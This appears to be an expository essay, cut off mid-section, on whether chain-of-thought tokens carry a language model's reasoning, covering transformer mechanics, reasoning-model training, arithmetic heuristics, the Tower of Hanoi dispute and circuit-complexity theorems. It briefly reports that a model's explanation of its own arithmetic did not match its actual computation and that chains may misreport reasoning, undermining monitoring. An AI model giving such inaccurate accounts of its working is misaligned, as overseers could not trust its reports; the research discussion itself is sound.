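# Chain-of-thought tokens as the locus of reasoning in language models

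## How a language model produces an answer step by step

A language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. The leading models now usually write out some working before they answer. Researchers call this intermediate text a chain of thought, or chain for short, and they disagree about what it does. Some hold that a model's reasoning takes place across the chain and shouldn't be sought inside a single step of the computation. Others doubt that the text has much to do with how the model arrives at its answer.

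### One forward pass

A language model is a neural network, made of many simple units arranged in layers and joined by connections. Each connection has a number called its weight. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights until the network predicts its training text well. The weights then stay fixed while people use the model.

Text enters the network as tokens. A token is a word or a fragment of a word, drawn from a fixed vocabulary. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, write the network's basic task as a conditional probability:

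P(tokenᵢ | token₁, token₂, …, tokenᵢ₋₁)

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, given all the tokens so far. After "To be or not to", a good model puts most of the probability on "be".

The dominant design for such networks is the transformer. It first turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers that initially contains no information about the surrounding sentence. Each layer then revises the vector, using attention to bring in context. For each token, the layer calculates how relevant the other tokens are and mixes in information from them in proportion. In Millière and Buckner's example, "The student chose the class because it was easy", attention lets the vector for "it" take up information from "class". In models that generate text, attention lets a token draw only on the tokens before it.

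The numbers the network computes along the way, including these vectors, are called activations. They change with the input, while the weights stay fixed. At the last layer, the network converts the final token's vector into a probability for every entry in the vocabulary. A forward pass is one complete run from the input tokens to these probabilities. Every pass goes through the same number of layers, whether the next token is the obvious end of a proverb or the result of a hard calculation, which limits what a single pass can compute.

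### The generation loop

A forward pass produces only probabilities, so ordinary software has to pick one token from the list. It may always pick the most probable token, or it may pick at random, with more probable tokens picked more often. This randomness is why the same question can get different answers. The software then adds the chosen token to the input and runs the network again on the longer sequence, so an answer of three hundred tokens takes about three hundred passes. This cycle, called the generation loop, repeats until the model produces a token that marks the end or the text reaches a length limit.

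Each pass adds only one token to the input for the next pass, and the weights stay the same. In practice, the software also stores the activations that attention will need again, called keys and values, in a "KV cache". This avoids recomputing activations for the whole text at every pass, so the software computes them only for the newest token. Caching works because each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so a new token cannot change the activations of those before it.

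The cache saves time, but the tokens and the weights determine its contents. If it is deleted, running the network over the same text reproduces the same activations, apart from rounding differences. Changing an early token invalidates everything cached after it. The programmer Ronacher (2026), in *What Is Reasoning*, describes a case of this in GPT-OSS, an OpenAI model whose weights are public. Its setting for how much reasoning to write is a line of text, such as "Reasoning: low", in the instructions that precede the conversation. Changing the setting therefore changes the text and invalidates the cache from that point on.

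A small arithmetic problem shows what the loop makes possible. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) asked a model how many apples a cafeteria has if it had 23, used 20 for lunch and bought 6 more. They first put a similar problem about tennis balls before the question, with only its final answer. The model also gave only an answer, 27, which is wrong. When they wrote out the tennis-ball solution in steps, the model wrote its own steps and reached the correct answer, 9. The table shows the passes that matter.

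| Way of asking | The input at that point ends in | The model adds |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | the question, then "The answer is" | 27 |
| Written chain | "So they had 23 - 20 =" | 3 |
| Written chain | "so they have 3 + 6 =" | 9 |
| Written chain | "The answer is" | 9 |

(A number like 27 may be one token or two, depending on the vocabulary.) When the model answered directly, the network had to get from the cafeteria problem to a number without any intermediate tokens. With the chain, the "3" from an earlier pass was already in the input when the model reached the second sum, and by the last row the answer itself was in the input too. The example shows how the output of one pass can become input to a later one, but it doesn't establish what exactly about the chain helped.

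### From scratchpads to reasoning models

Early language models wrote out chains of thought only when people made them do so. Researchers had been training networks to produce explanations in words since at least 2017, but the work closest to present practice is *Show Your Work* (Nye, Andreassen and colleagues, 2021). Large models could write simple computer programs but had trouble adding long numbers. *Show Your Work* attributes this partly to the single forward pass, which allows the same amount of computation for every sum, however long. Nye and colleagues kept the architecture the same but trained models on text that included the steps of a calculation between the question and the answer, in a space they called a scratchpad. For 29 + 57, the scratchpad records that 9 + 7 gives 6 with 1 to carry, then that 2 + 5 + 1 gives 8, and the answer 86 follows.

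Nye and colleagues trained models on sums of up to eight digits and then tested them on nine and ten. Models without a scratchpad failed completely on the longer sums, while those with one improved as they got larger. On a harder task, predicting the output of a short synthetic Python program, the scratchpad raised accuracy from 20% to 41.5%. But when the only training data was 374 programming tasks written by people, using the scratchpad was less accurate than answering directly, at 5% compared with 10%.

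Wei and colleagues did without the special training. They put eight sample problems with worked solutions in the prompt, ahead of the real question, and let the model continue in the same way. They called this chain-of-thought prompting. It raised the score of PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion weights, from 17.9% to 56.9% on GSM8K, a standard set of math word problems. Models with far fewer than about 100 billion weights wrote fluent but illogical chains and did worse than when they answered directly.

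A few months later, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) showed in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* that even the worked examples were dispensable. They added "Let's think step by step." after the question and let the model continue from there. They then made its output part of the next input, followed by "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is", and ran the model again to get a number. On MultiArith, a set of multi-step arithmetic problems, accuracy for one version of GPT-3 rose from 17.7% to 78.7% with the added sentence. On CommonsenseQA, which tests everyday knowledge more than calculation, the score fell from 68.8% to 64.6%.

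These figures are now of historical interest, because by September 2024 OpenAI considered GSM8K too easy to tell the best models apart. That month, OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) introduced o1. More importantly, OpenAI had trained o1 to write its chains using reinforcement learning, a method in which a model makes many attempts at a task and training makes the successful kinds of attempt more likely. Models trained in this way are called reasoning models. o1 went step by step without being asked. On the 2024 AIME, a contest for the strongest American high-school mathematicians, OpenAI's earlier GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems on average, and o1 solved 74% with one attempt at each. o1's accuracy also rose the longer it spent on the chain.

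OpenAI gave few details of the training, but the Chinese company DeepSeek described its own in detail in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) and released the resulting models for anyone to download. Its first experiment, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, started from a model trained to predict text, with no further training on examples of good reasoning. DeepSeek used a template to instruct the model to put its reasoning between one pair of markers and its answer between another. The main training signal was an outcome reward, a score that depends only on the final answer. For mathematics problems, a rule compared the answer with the known solution, and for programming problems, a compiler ran the program against test cases. The only other reward was for using the markers correctly, so the reasoning steps themselves were not graded.

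During training, DeepSeek-R1-Zero's score on the same AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its chains grew steadily longer, though the reward did not depend on length. The chains were also hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese partway through. DeepSeek therefore put the finished DeepSeek-R1 through further stages of training, one of which rewarded chains for keeping to one language.

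### Chains in late 2026

Chain-of-thought reasoning began as a prompting technique, but leading models now normally use it, and customers often cannot turn it off. Anthropic's developer documentation page *Thinking* lists Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 among the models that reject requests to disable it, although a model may still skip it for simple questions. OpenAI has the same rule for GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, and tells developers to expect between a few hundred and tens of thousands of reasoning tokens, depending on the problem. Google's *Gemini thinking*, which covers the slightly older Gemini 3 series, states that it cannot be disabled for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Some smaller models, such as Claude Haiku 5.5, still let customers turn it off.

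As Ronacher explains, a model writes its chain of thought as part of its response, in the same kind of tokens as the answer. Special tokens mark where the chain begins and ends, and a program uses them to separate it from the answer. This makes it easy to hide the chain from users, as the large companies do. When OpenAI launched o1, it decided not to show raw chains. It wanted to be able to monitor them for signs of, say, manipulation, and held that it therefore must not train them to comply with its policies. But it did not want to show users such unpolished text, and it also cited competitive advantage. Anthropic and Google have also chosen to hide raw chains.

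Users see a summary of the chain of thought, if they see any of it. In an example from Anthropic's documentation, a developer asks Claude for the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462. The response shows three lines of division (1071 = 2 × 462 + 147, and so on down to a remainder of zero), then the answer, 21. Those three lines are a summary of the working, written by a different model. The model that solves the problem never receives the summary, so the summary cannot have contributed to the answer. In a longer exchange, Anthropic's system sends the developer an encrypted copy of the original chain, and the developer returns it unchanged so that the server can restore the original text to the model's input.

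This seriously restricts research. To find out what a chain does, an experimenter needs the actual tokens, and preferably a way to delete some, alter others and let the model continue from the altered text. Outsiders can do all of this with open-weight models such as DeepSeek-R1, whose weights are public, but mostly cannot with closed models. Most experiments on the chain itself therefore either use open-weight models or come from the companies. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* reports that even OpenAI's best-known result of spring 2026, a solution to a famous open problem in geometry, was released with a rewritten summary of the chain, which two human experts had prepared with the help of another OpenAI model. Every researcher interviewed for that essay, including critics of the models, accepted that unfavourable results from smaller open models may not hold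 for the newest commercial ones.

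## The argument that single-pass heuristics are beside the point

Some of the best evidence that language models don't reason comes from studies of a single forward pass. Researchers give a model a question it can answer with its next token and trace how the network produces that token. In arithmetic, they have found collections of heuristics, rules that each work only for certain kinds of inputs, instead of a general method for adding or subtracting. One reply accepts these findings but denies that they settle anything about a model that writes a chain of thought before answering.

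### Heuristics inside one pass

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied four open-weight models on short problems such as "226 − 68 =". They kept the numbers small enough that every operand and result was a single token. In Llama3-8B, the model they describe most fully, that means whole numbers up to 1,000. The model therefore had to produce the answer, 158, in one pass.

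To find the parts of the network that do the calculation, the researchers ran the model on one problem but swapped in a component's activations from another, such as "21 + 17 =". If the swap made 158 less likely, or the other problem's answer more likely, that component mattered to the calculation. They found a circuit, a subset of components that by itself accounted for 96% of the model's performance on these problems.

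In the circuit, attention brings the two numbers and the operator together at the last position. From about the middle of the network onward, individual neurons (the network's simple units) raise the probability of particular answers. About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5% of the total, were enough. One of them responds to subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and favours numbers in that range. Others respond, for example, to whether the first number is even. No single neuron picks out 158, but the small effects of many neurons combine to produce it.

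Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of these neurons to a simple rule of this kind. When they switched off all the neurons for one rule, accuracy on the problems that fit the rule fell by an average of 29 points, from 95%. It didn't fall to zero, partly because other rules still favoured the right answer. They conclude that the models rely on a "bag of heuristics" rather than running a robust algorithm or simply memorising answers.

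Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) found something similar in a commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, they traced how it adds 36 and 59. One path estimates the sum as somewhere near 92. A parallel path works like a lookup table for last digits, in which a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together they yield 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it wrote that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. Their trace of that exchange showed the same two paths and no carrying.

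Their method works through a simplified replica of the model and, by their own estimate, gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. But the pattern also appears in Othello-GPT, a small transformer discussed by Millière and Buckner that learned the board game Othello from game transcripts. It tracks the board with a large collection of local and sometimes conflicting rules.

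One could easily conclude from this that language models do not reason. On one common view, reasoning means applying a procedure that works the same way whatever the contents, so using a collection of rules for particular patterns does not count.

### The reply

The reply can be set out in four steps:

1. The findings concern one forward pass.
2. Models solve hard problems over many passes of the generation loop.
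3. A process can follow a general procedure even if every step in it is a lookup or a heuristic.
4. So heuristics within one pass do not show that the whole process fails to reason.

Adding in columns, as children learn to do it, illustrates the third step. To add 4,786 and 2,957, a person starts with the ones and works leftward:

| Column | Digits | Carried in | Sum | Write | Carry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
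| Ones | 6 + 7 | 0 | 13 | 3 | 1 |
| Tens | 8 + 5 | 1 | 14 | 4 | 1 |
| Hundreds | 7 + 9 | 1 | 17 | 7 | 1 |
| Thousands | 4 + 2 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 0 |

The written digits, from the last row to the first, give 7,743. Most adults remember that 6 + 7 is 13 rather than working it out. Each row depends only on two digits and a carry of 0 or 1, so a table with 10 × 10 × 2 = 200 entries covers every possible row. With those entries and the rule for carrying, a person can add numbers of any length. A table of finished answers would need 100 million entries just for pairs of numbers with up to four digits, and it wouldn't cover five-digit numbers.

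The generality comes from how the rows are combined. Someone who studied only the recall of "6 + 7 = 13" would find a memorised fact and no method. A language model would need several passes for each row. It would write the carry into the text, as in Nye and colleagues' scratchpads, and the passes for the next row could use it.

Computer science has a classic example of the same thing. In 1936 Alan Turing described an abstract machine that reads and writes symbols on a tape, one square at a time. A fixed table controls it. For each combination of the machine's current state and the symbol in front of it, the table gives the symbol to write, the direction to move and the next state. To add 1 to a binary number, the machine can start at the right-hand end with only three entries:

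- If the symbol is 1, write 0, move left and continue.
- If the symbol is 0, write 1 and stop.
- If the square is blank, write 1 and stop.

This turns 1011 (eleven) into 1100 (twelve), and it works for binary numbers of any length. Every step is a lookup. With larger tables and enough tape, machines of this kind can do any calculation a digital computer can, so we can infer almost nothing about what a process as a whole can do from the fact that its steps are lookups.

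### How well the premises hold up

The experiments do concern a single pass, but anyone making this reply shouldn't concede that a pass contains only shallow rules. Nikankin and colleagues point out that their models process a number like 226 as a single token, while the methods people use depend on separating the digits. Models that process numbers digit by digit might work differently.

Lindsey and colleagues also found several steps of inference within one pass. When they gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the words "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the network first activated its representation of Texas, then used it to reach Austin. When they suppressed Texas and activated California in its place, the model answered Sacramento. The model even reused its lookup for 6 plus 9 when predicting the publication year of volume 36 of a journal, counting from 1959. For the expression (4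 + 5) * 3, it used similar machinery to get the intermediate result 9 before reaching 27.

Millière and Buckner describe an even clearer case, a transformer that learned to trace variables through short symbolic programs. Its method did not depend on which variables or values the program contained. So some passes do contain general procedures, at least in small networks trained for the purpose. The reply still holds, because it claims only that heuristics within a pass don't settle what kind of process the loop is.

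A more serious difficulty is easy to miss in the column example. The model also has to pick out the 8 and the 5 as the next digits, account for the carry and recognise when the sum is finished, and it does all of this inside forward passes too. If it uses heuristics to make these choices, the procedure is only as general as those heuristics.

This need not defeat the argument, because a Turing machine's table also determines what to do next. But the table is exact and covers every situation the machine can meet, whereas a model's heuristic for finding the next column might work in a ten-digit sum and fail in a fifty-digit one. The third premise is therefore true about what is possible, but whether it describes a real model depends on how reliably the model chooses the next step across all the situations the procedure creates.

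Raju and Netrapalli (2026) offer some evidence on this in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, where they asked three reasoning models to add numbers of increasing length. They had derived a curve for how accuracy should fall if a model uses the same method throughout and small inaccuracies in its attention add up. Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-R1 followed the curve. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most accurate of the three, did not follow it at all, and Raju and Netrapalli suspect that it used different methods for different lengths.

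They then wrote a prompt that spelled out a digit-by-digit method without using the word "addition" and asked for every intermediate result. Now all three models followed the curve. This evidence is indirect, because a curve can fit for more than one reason. Still, it suggests that a model can follow one general procedure across a chain when the prompt prescribes it, and may not do so otherwise.

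The second premise, that models solve hard problems by running the loop, applies less widely than it seems to, because models answer many questions without any chain. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* covers 14 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.5, on 43 benchmarks that include mathematics and coding. The models had to answer without writing any reasoning first, and the researchers measured the difficulty of the questions by how long people take to solve them. Anyone who defends the models' reasoning in these cases has to look at what happens inside the passes. And if a model could have answered directly, writing a chain first doesn't show that the answer depended on the chain.

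### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

A sceptic can also accept the whole argument and reply that the chain is a patchwork of heuristics too. The best-known evidence for this comes from Apple, where *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, June 2025) tested reasoning models on four kinds of puzzle that could be made gradually larger without changing the rules.

One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third as a spare. Only one disk may move at a time, and a larger disk may never lie on a smaller one. The shortest solution for N disks takes 2ᴺ − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks and 255 for eight. A short rule generates all the moves. To move eight disks, the player moves the top seven to the spare peg, moves the largest to the target peg, and then moves the seven on top of it, using the same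 rule for each smaller stack.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, using a chain of thought, solved the five-disk puzzle almost every time. But the reasoning models' accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks and fell to nearly zero beyond that. Up to a point, the models wrote longer chains for larger puzzles. Near the collapse, the chains got shorter, even though the models had plenty of tokens left.

Other results bear more directly on whether the chains followed a general procedure. When the researchers put the solution algorithm in the prompt, the models' accuracy collapsed at about the same puzzle size as before. Claude made over 100 correct moves with ten disks but went wrong before the fiftieth move with twelve, although the rule is the same. It also failed a river-crossing puzzle that takes just 11 moves. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that larger versions of the river puzzle are rare on the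 web, so the models had probably seen few in training. If the models were applying a general method, familiarity should have mattered less.

Critics responded within days. Lawsen (2025) published *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a comment he credits mostly to Anthropic's Claude Opus. It pointed out that some of the river puzzles had no solution. With six or more pairs of people and a boat for three, the rules make it impossible to get everyone across, yet Apple had counted these puzzles as failures by the models. Lawsen also calculated that a full list of moves for the Tower of Hanoi would exceed the length limit at around 13 disks. In a small trial, several models had no trouble writing a program that prints the solution for 15 disks.

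*A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"* (Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan, 2025) makes the related argument that the models failed at execution rather than reasoning. Without tools, OpenAI's o4-mini sometimes declared solvable river-crossing puzzles impossible. When it could run code, it tested its first plan for 20 pairs, found that it failed, and replaced it with one that worked.

Apple's revised version leaves out the unsolvable puzzles and the Tower of Hanoi with more than 12 disks, but the main result still holds. Lawsen acknowledges that the collapse came well below the length limit but attributes it to models cutting their answers short. That explanation fits poorly with where the errors occurred. With eight disks, the first illegal move typically came at around move 40 of 255. Random choice of tokens doesn't explain the collapse either. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18% of the eight-disk puzzles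 when it sampled tokens randomly, and none when it always took the most probable token.

The experiments with code show that the models knew the procedure. But the computer that runs the program performs the 32,767 moves for 15 disks, so the experiments don't show whether a chain of thought can carry out the procedure, which is what matters for the reply.

Raju and Netrapalli's explanation of the collapse is more useful. They gave models a simple rule for each move and numbered the disks in random order, so that a memorised solution would not help. Accuracy still fell as the number of moves grew, following their curve for small accumulating errors. On this account, the model follows the procedure but eventually makes a mistake. Many people also go wrong with eight disks, as even Communications of the ACM's *A Knockout Blow for LLMs* concedes, though it took Apple's results as a serious defeat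 for language models. However, accumulating errors don't obviously explain why the chains got shorter near the collapse.

Newer models do much better on these kinds of puzzles. In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025), GPT-5-mini solved 73% of a range of Tower of Hanoi problems without special help. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that most models still broke down on the river puzzle as the difficulty rose, but Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 Pro did not.

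Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) report the most thorough test in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*. They generated 360 new planning problems, including some with up to 477 blocks to restack, allowed the models no tools and checked every plan with a program. GPT-3.5 solved none and GPT-4.1 solved 20. GPT-5 solved 205, and one of its valid plans had 1,729 steps. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245, more than the 234 solved by the best conventional planning program.

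To find out how much the models relied on familiar words, Corrêa and colleagues replaced every name in the problems with a random string. DeepSeek-R1 dropped from 157 solved problems to 93, but Gemini 3.1 Pro only dropped from 245 to 231. Gemini's chains showed that it often recognised a well-known puzzle behind the random names, so training on similar problems may have helped. But it recognised puzzles in only four of the eight kinds of problem, and in each of the other four it solved at most 4 fewer problems out of 45. When restacking blocks, it often put every block on the table and then built the required stacks from scratch, a method that works for any arrangement.

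Researchers still disagree about what such progress means. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that Apple's results came from a training quirk in models that are now obsolete, and that models from GPT-5.5 onward do not have the problem. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, thinks newer models can go further before they break down, but most of the time they probably haven't learned the algorithm. His working hypothesis is that they perform "approximate retrieval". On this view, the tokens of the chain make the model more likely to produce something resembling the worked solutions in its training data.

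The results with random names are evidence against a simple version of that hypothesis, though a higher score alone can't show whether a model is using a general procedure or a very large stock of partial ones. The newer results do show that Apple's study isn't evidence that chains in general break down at a few dozen steps.

### Four claims about the written steps

The reply depends on the chain doing something, but there are several things it might do. Four claims are easy to confuse:

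| Claim | What it means |
|---|---|
| Computational | The model can solve some problems only if it writes intermediate tokens. |
| Causal | In a given case, the written steps make a difference to the answer. |
| Constitutive | The written steps are part of the reasoning, and not merely an aid to it or a product of it. |
| Descriptive | The written steps, read as ordinary language, truly report how the model reached the answer. |

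Researchers usually discuss the descriptive claim under the name of faithfulness.

The computational claim implies the causal one for the problems it covers. If a model needs intermediate tokens to solve a problem, and it solves the problem by more than luck, then the tokens affected its answer. The reverse does not hold, because steps can affect an answer even when the model doesn't need them. For example, a model that could have given the right sum directly may write out a chain, make a mistake in it and carry the mistake through to a wrong answer.

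The constitutive claim also implies the causal one, at least for the chain as a whole, since text with no effect on the answer could hardly be part of how the model worked it out. Again, the reverse does not hold. Coffee may help someone find a proof they would otherwise have missed, but nobody counts it as part of the reasoning. Showing that the written steps affect the answer is therefore not enough to show that they are part of the reasoning.

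Neither the descriptive claim nor the causal claim implies the other. A network might work through every step internally and write the steps down as a by-product, so that the chain is accurate but has no effect on the answer. A chain might also lead the model to its answer while omitting something important or using words in a way no reader would guess.

Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of how it added 36 and 59 shows that a text's accuracy depends on which process it is supposed to describe. The model wrote about carrying the 1 after it had already answered, so the account could not have helped produce the answer, and it was false as a description of the pass that did. If the model had written the same words before answering, and had used each result in the next step, they could have been an accurate record of the loop. They still would not have shown how a single pass computed 6 + 9 = 15.

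The reply does not depend on the descriptive claim, because none of its premises concerns what the words mean to a reader. A model could add in columns just as well if it wrote "q" for every carried 1, as long as later passes treated "q" as a carry. Evidence that chains misreport how models reach their answers doesn't refute the reply, though it is a problem for anyone who hopes to supervise a model by reading its chain.

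The reply also doesn't depend on the computational claim. It holds as long as the loop solves the problem, even if the model could have solved it without the loop. The constitutive claim is needed only for the stronger conclusion that the reasoning takes place partly in the text.

But the reply does need the causal claim. If the carries that a model writes have no effect on the digits that follow, it must have got 7,743 in some other way, and the heuristics inside its passes become relevant again. Millière and Buckner raise this concern about reasoning models, noting that what a person writes at one step of a proof is a key part of the input to the next, but that this is not necessarily so for a model. Later passes receive every written token, but they can give a token so little weight that it makes no difference.

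An experimenter could check this with the column sum by changing the first carried 1 to a 0 in the model's text and letting the model continue. If the model uses the written carry, the tens column will come to 13 instead of 14, and the final answer will be 7,733. If the answer is still 7,743, either the model didn't use the written carry or it corrected the error, and the experimenter needs another test to tell which.

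## What writing intermediate steps adds to the computation

The computational claim is that some problems can't be solved without intermediate tokens. Part of the argument for it is based on how a transformer passes information between its layers, not on experiments.

### The depth limit

In each layer, a token's new vector depends only on vectors from the layer below, for that token and the ones before it. If v(i, l) is the vector for token i after layer l, then

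v(i, l) = Fₗ(v(1, l−1), v(2, l−1), …, v(i, l−1))

where Fₗ is the short, fixed series of operations in that layer. Layer 8 can use anything layer 7 computed for earlier tokens, but nothing from layer 9. In a model with 60 layers, a series of operations that each depend on the one before can therefore run through at most 60 layers, as long as it runs through activations alone.

A longer text doesn't increase the number of steps the network can do in sequence, because the network computes the extra vectors side by side. Storing keys and values doesn't increase it either. A later pass can use what an earlier pass computed at layer 30, but only from layer 31 upward, so a computation that continues in the later pass has only the layers above 30 left.

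In a 60-layer model, only the chosen token goes from the top layer of one pass to the first layer of the next. The next pass can then apply up to 60 more layers of computation. Generating 500 tokens raises the longest possible series of computations from 60 layers to 500 × 60 = 30,000. Any series longer than 60 layers has to go through at least one token.

A token chosen from a vocabulary of 100,000 conveys at most log₂ 100,000 ≈ 16.6 bits, about as much as 17 yes-or-no answers. The vector at the top of a large model consists of thousands of numbers, but any information in it that doesn't affect the choice of token never reaches the lower layers of the next pass. A step that has to convey more than 17 bits therefore needs more than one token, and 500 tokens carry at most about 8,300 bits, roughly a kilobyte.

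### Tracking five shuffled objects

Suppose five objects, A to E, stand in a row and someone keeps swapping two of them. The task is to give the final order. With a chain, a model can write the new order after each swap:

| Places swapped | Order written |
|---|---|
| (start) | A B C D E |
| 1 and 2 | B A C D E |
| 2 and 5 | B E C D A |
| 1 and 3 | C E B D A |
| 3 and 4 | C E D B A |
| 2 and 5 | C A D B E |

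Each row depends only on the row above it and one swap. Five objects have 120 possible orders and there are 10 possible swaps, so a model that has memorized 1,200 cases can write any row of any shuffle. An order takes about 7 bits, well within the capacity of one token.

A model that answers immediately has to work out the whole shuffle inside its layers. At one swap per layer, a 60-layer model could handle 60 swaps. It could handle more by combining the first two swaps into a single rearrangement, combining the next two at the same time, and so on, then combining the results in pairs. Each round halves the number of rearrangements, so 1,000 swaps take 10 rounds. Even if each round took two layers, 60 layers would be enough for a billion swaps.

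The depth limit alone therefore shows that no fixed number of layers can handle shuffles of every length by this method, but not that a 60-layer model needs a chain for any shuffle it is likely to be given. To show that no other method would work either, researchers have turned to circuit complexity theory.

### What the theorems establish

A Boolean circuit is a network of gates that work on ones and zeros. An AND gate gives 1 if all its inputs are 1, an OR gate gives 1 if any of them is, and a NOT gate reverses its input. The depth of a circuit is the longest path from an input to the output. Computer scientists group problems into complexity classes according to how the necessary resources grow with the length of the input:

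| Class | What can solve the problems in it |
|---|---|
| AC⁰ | Circuits whose depth stays fixed, however long the input |
| TC⁰ | The same, with extra gates that give 1 if more than half of their inputs are 1 |
| NC¹ | Circuits of two-input gates whose depth grows like the logarithm of the input length |
| L | Programs whose working memory grows like the logarithm of the input length |
| P | Programs whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input length |

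In the three circuit classes, the number of gates also cannot grow faster than a fixed power of the input length. Each class contains the ones above it.

A transformer without a chain resembles a circuit of fixed depth. The overview *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) reports that essentially all known results place such transformers inside TC⁰. Tracking five objects as they are swapped belongs to NC¹, because combining the swaps in pairs needs only logarithmic depth. David Barrington proved in 1986 that this problem is also as hard as any in NC¹, since simple circuits can translate every other problem in the class into it. Fixed-depth circuits can track four objects. If they could also track five, TC⁰ and NC¹ would be the same class, and most researchers believe they are not.

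*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) shows that if TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, a transformer with a fixed number of layers cannot track five objects through arbitrarily long sequences of shuffles without a chain of thought. It can do so with a chain whose length is proportional to the number of shuffles.

They also proved, more generally, that a transformer can imitate any circuit of T gates by writing T steps. At each step, attention fetches one gate's inputs from the question or from earlier steps, the layer's other operations compute the gate's result, and the model writes that result as the next token. In their words, writing the token back "resets" the depth to zero. The theorem allows a different set of weights for each input length, and the circuit's wiring is stored in the signals that mark each token's position.

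Very short chains add little. Ten yes-or-no tokens allow only 1,024 possible chains, so a circuit can try them all in parallel and keep the consistent one. This works whenever the number of steps grows only logarithmically with the input length, and Li and colleagues proved that the transformers they studied remain in the fixed-depth classes with chains of that length. Trying every chain is impractical for longer chains, since 500 yes-or-no tokens allow 2⁵⁰⁰ of them.

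They tested the theory by training shallow transformers from scratch, using arbitrary rearrangements of five objects instead of swaps. Without a chain, accuracy mostly stayed around 20%, no better than guessing a number from 1 to 5. It stayed low even when training supplied the intermediate orders as extra targets, which makes it less likely that the chain helped only by giving the model more to learn from. With the chain, the models learned the task well. Even without a chain, shallow models could add reasonably long sequences of numbers and give the remainder after division by 7, a task that a circuit can do in parallel.

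Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, had already worked out how the power of a transformer depends on the length of its chain:

| Written steps for an input of n tokens | With n = 1,000 | What transformers can solve |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| In proportion to log n | about 10 | Only problems in L |
| In proportion to n | about 1,000 | Everything a finite-state machine can solve, and possibly more |
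| Any fixed power of n | 1,000,000 for n² | Exactly the problems in P |

A finite-state machine is a device with a fixed number of possible states, such as the 120 orders of five objects. For an input of n tokens, a chain of about n² steps is enough to find out whether a route exists between two points in a network of one-way streets. Transformers probably cannot do this for networks of every size without a chain. But for an input of a thousand tokens, n² is a million steps, which is a very long chain. Merrill and Sabharwal expected the longest chains in their theorem to be impractical with large models, and they knew of no concrete problem for which a logarithmic number of steps would help.

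Their proof has the transformer imitate a Turing machine, with one token for each of the machine's steps. The token records which symbol the machine wrote, which way it moved and which state it is in. Because the text never contains a copy of the tape, the network finds the symbol on the current square by adding up the recorded moves to get the position, then looking for the last symbol written there. Each token can be small because the network can still read all the earlier ones.

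The transformers in these proofs are somewhat idealised. Merrill and Sabharwal let numerical precision grow with the logarithm of the text length so that the network can represent positions in a long text. To prove what chains make possible, they also assume that attention weights the tokens it selects equally and ignores the rest, that a token doesn't attend to itself, and that the network can rescale chosen parts of a vector separately. Their proofs of what transformers cannot do don't need these extra assumptions.

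They do assume that the classes differ, which was still unproved in late 2026, even though AI systems had just settled many open problems. In October alone, OpenAI released solutions to 372 of them, according to Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026). In November, Anthropic released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, which shows that certain formulas are hard for circuits that only add and multiply numbers. But such circuits may be much weaker than ordinary ones, and the proof supplies no technique for separating the traditional classes, as the computer scientist Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026). Separating them is difficult because a proof has to rule out every possible circuit of a given kind. Fortnow makes the same point about P versus NP in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), and doesn't expect an answer in his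 lifetime.

Some results don't depend on any unproved assumption. Li and colleagues showed that transformers without a chain fall inside AC⁰ when their numbers have fixed precision, as they do on real computers. Mathematicians proved decades ago that AC⁰ circuits cannot tell whether a long string contains an even number of 1s. A transformer with a chain can do this easily by writing, for each symbol, whether the count so far is even or odd.

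Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026), in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought*, proved that once the number of steps is at least n, raising it even slightly, say from n to n^1.01, lets transformers solve problems they couldn't solve before. Their proof builds on the time hierarchy theorem, a result that computers can solve more problems when they have more time. So some problems require a chain, at least for the transformers in their model. However, this argument concerns total work, not depth. A transformer that answers immediately does a limited amount of work for each pair of tokens, so it must fail on any problem that takes much more work than that, even if the work could run in parallel.

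### Dots instead of steps

A written step adds depth to the computation because its token carries a result back to the first layer. It also adds parallel work because each extra token gives the network another column of vectors to compute. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) separated these effects by replacing the steps with a row of dots.

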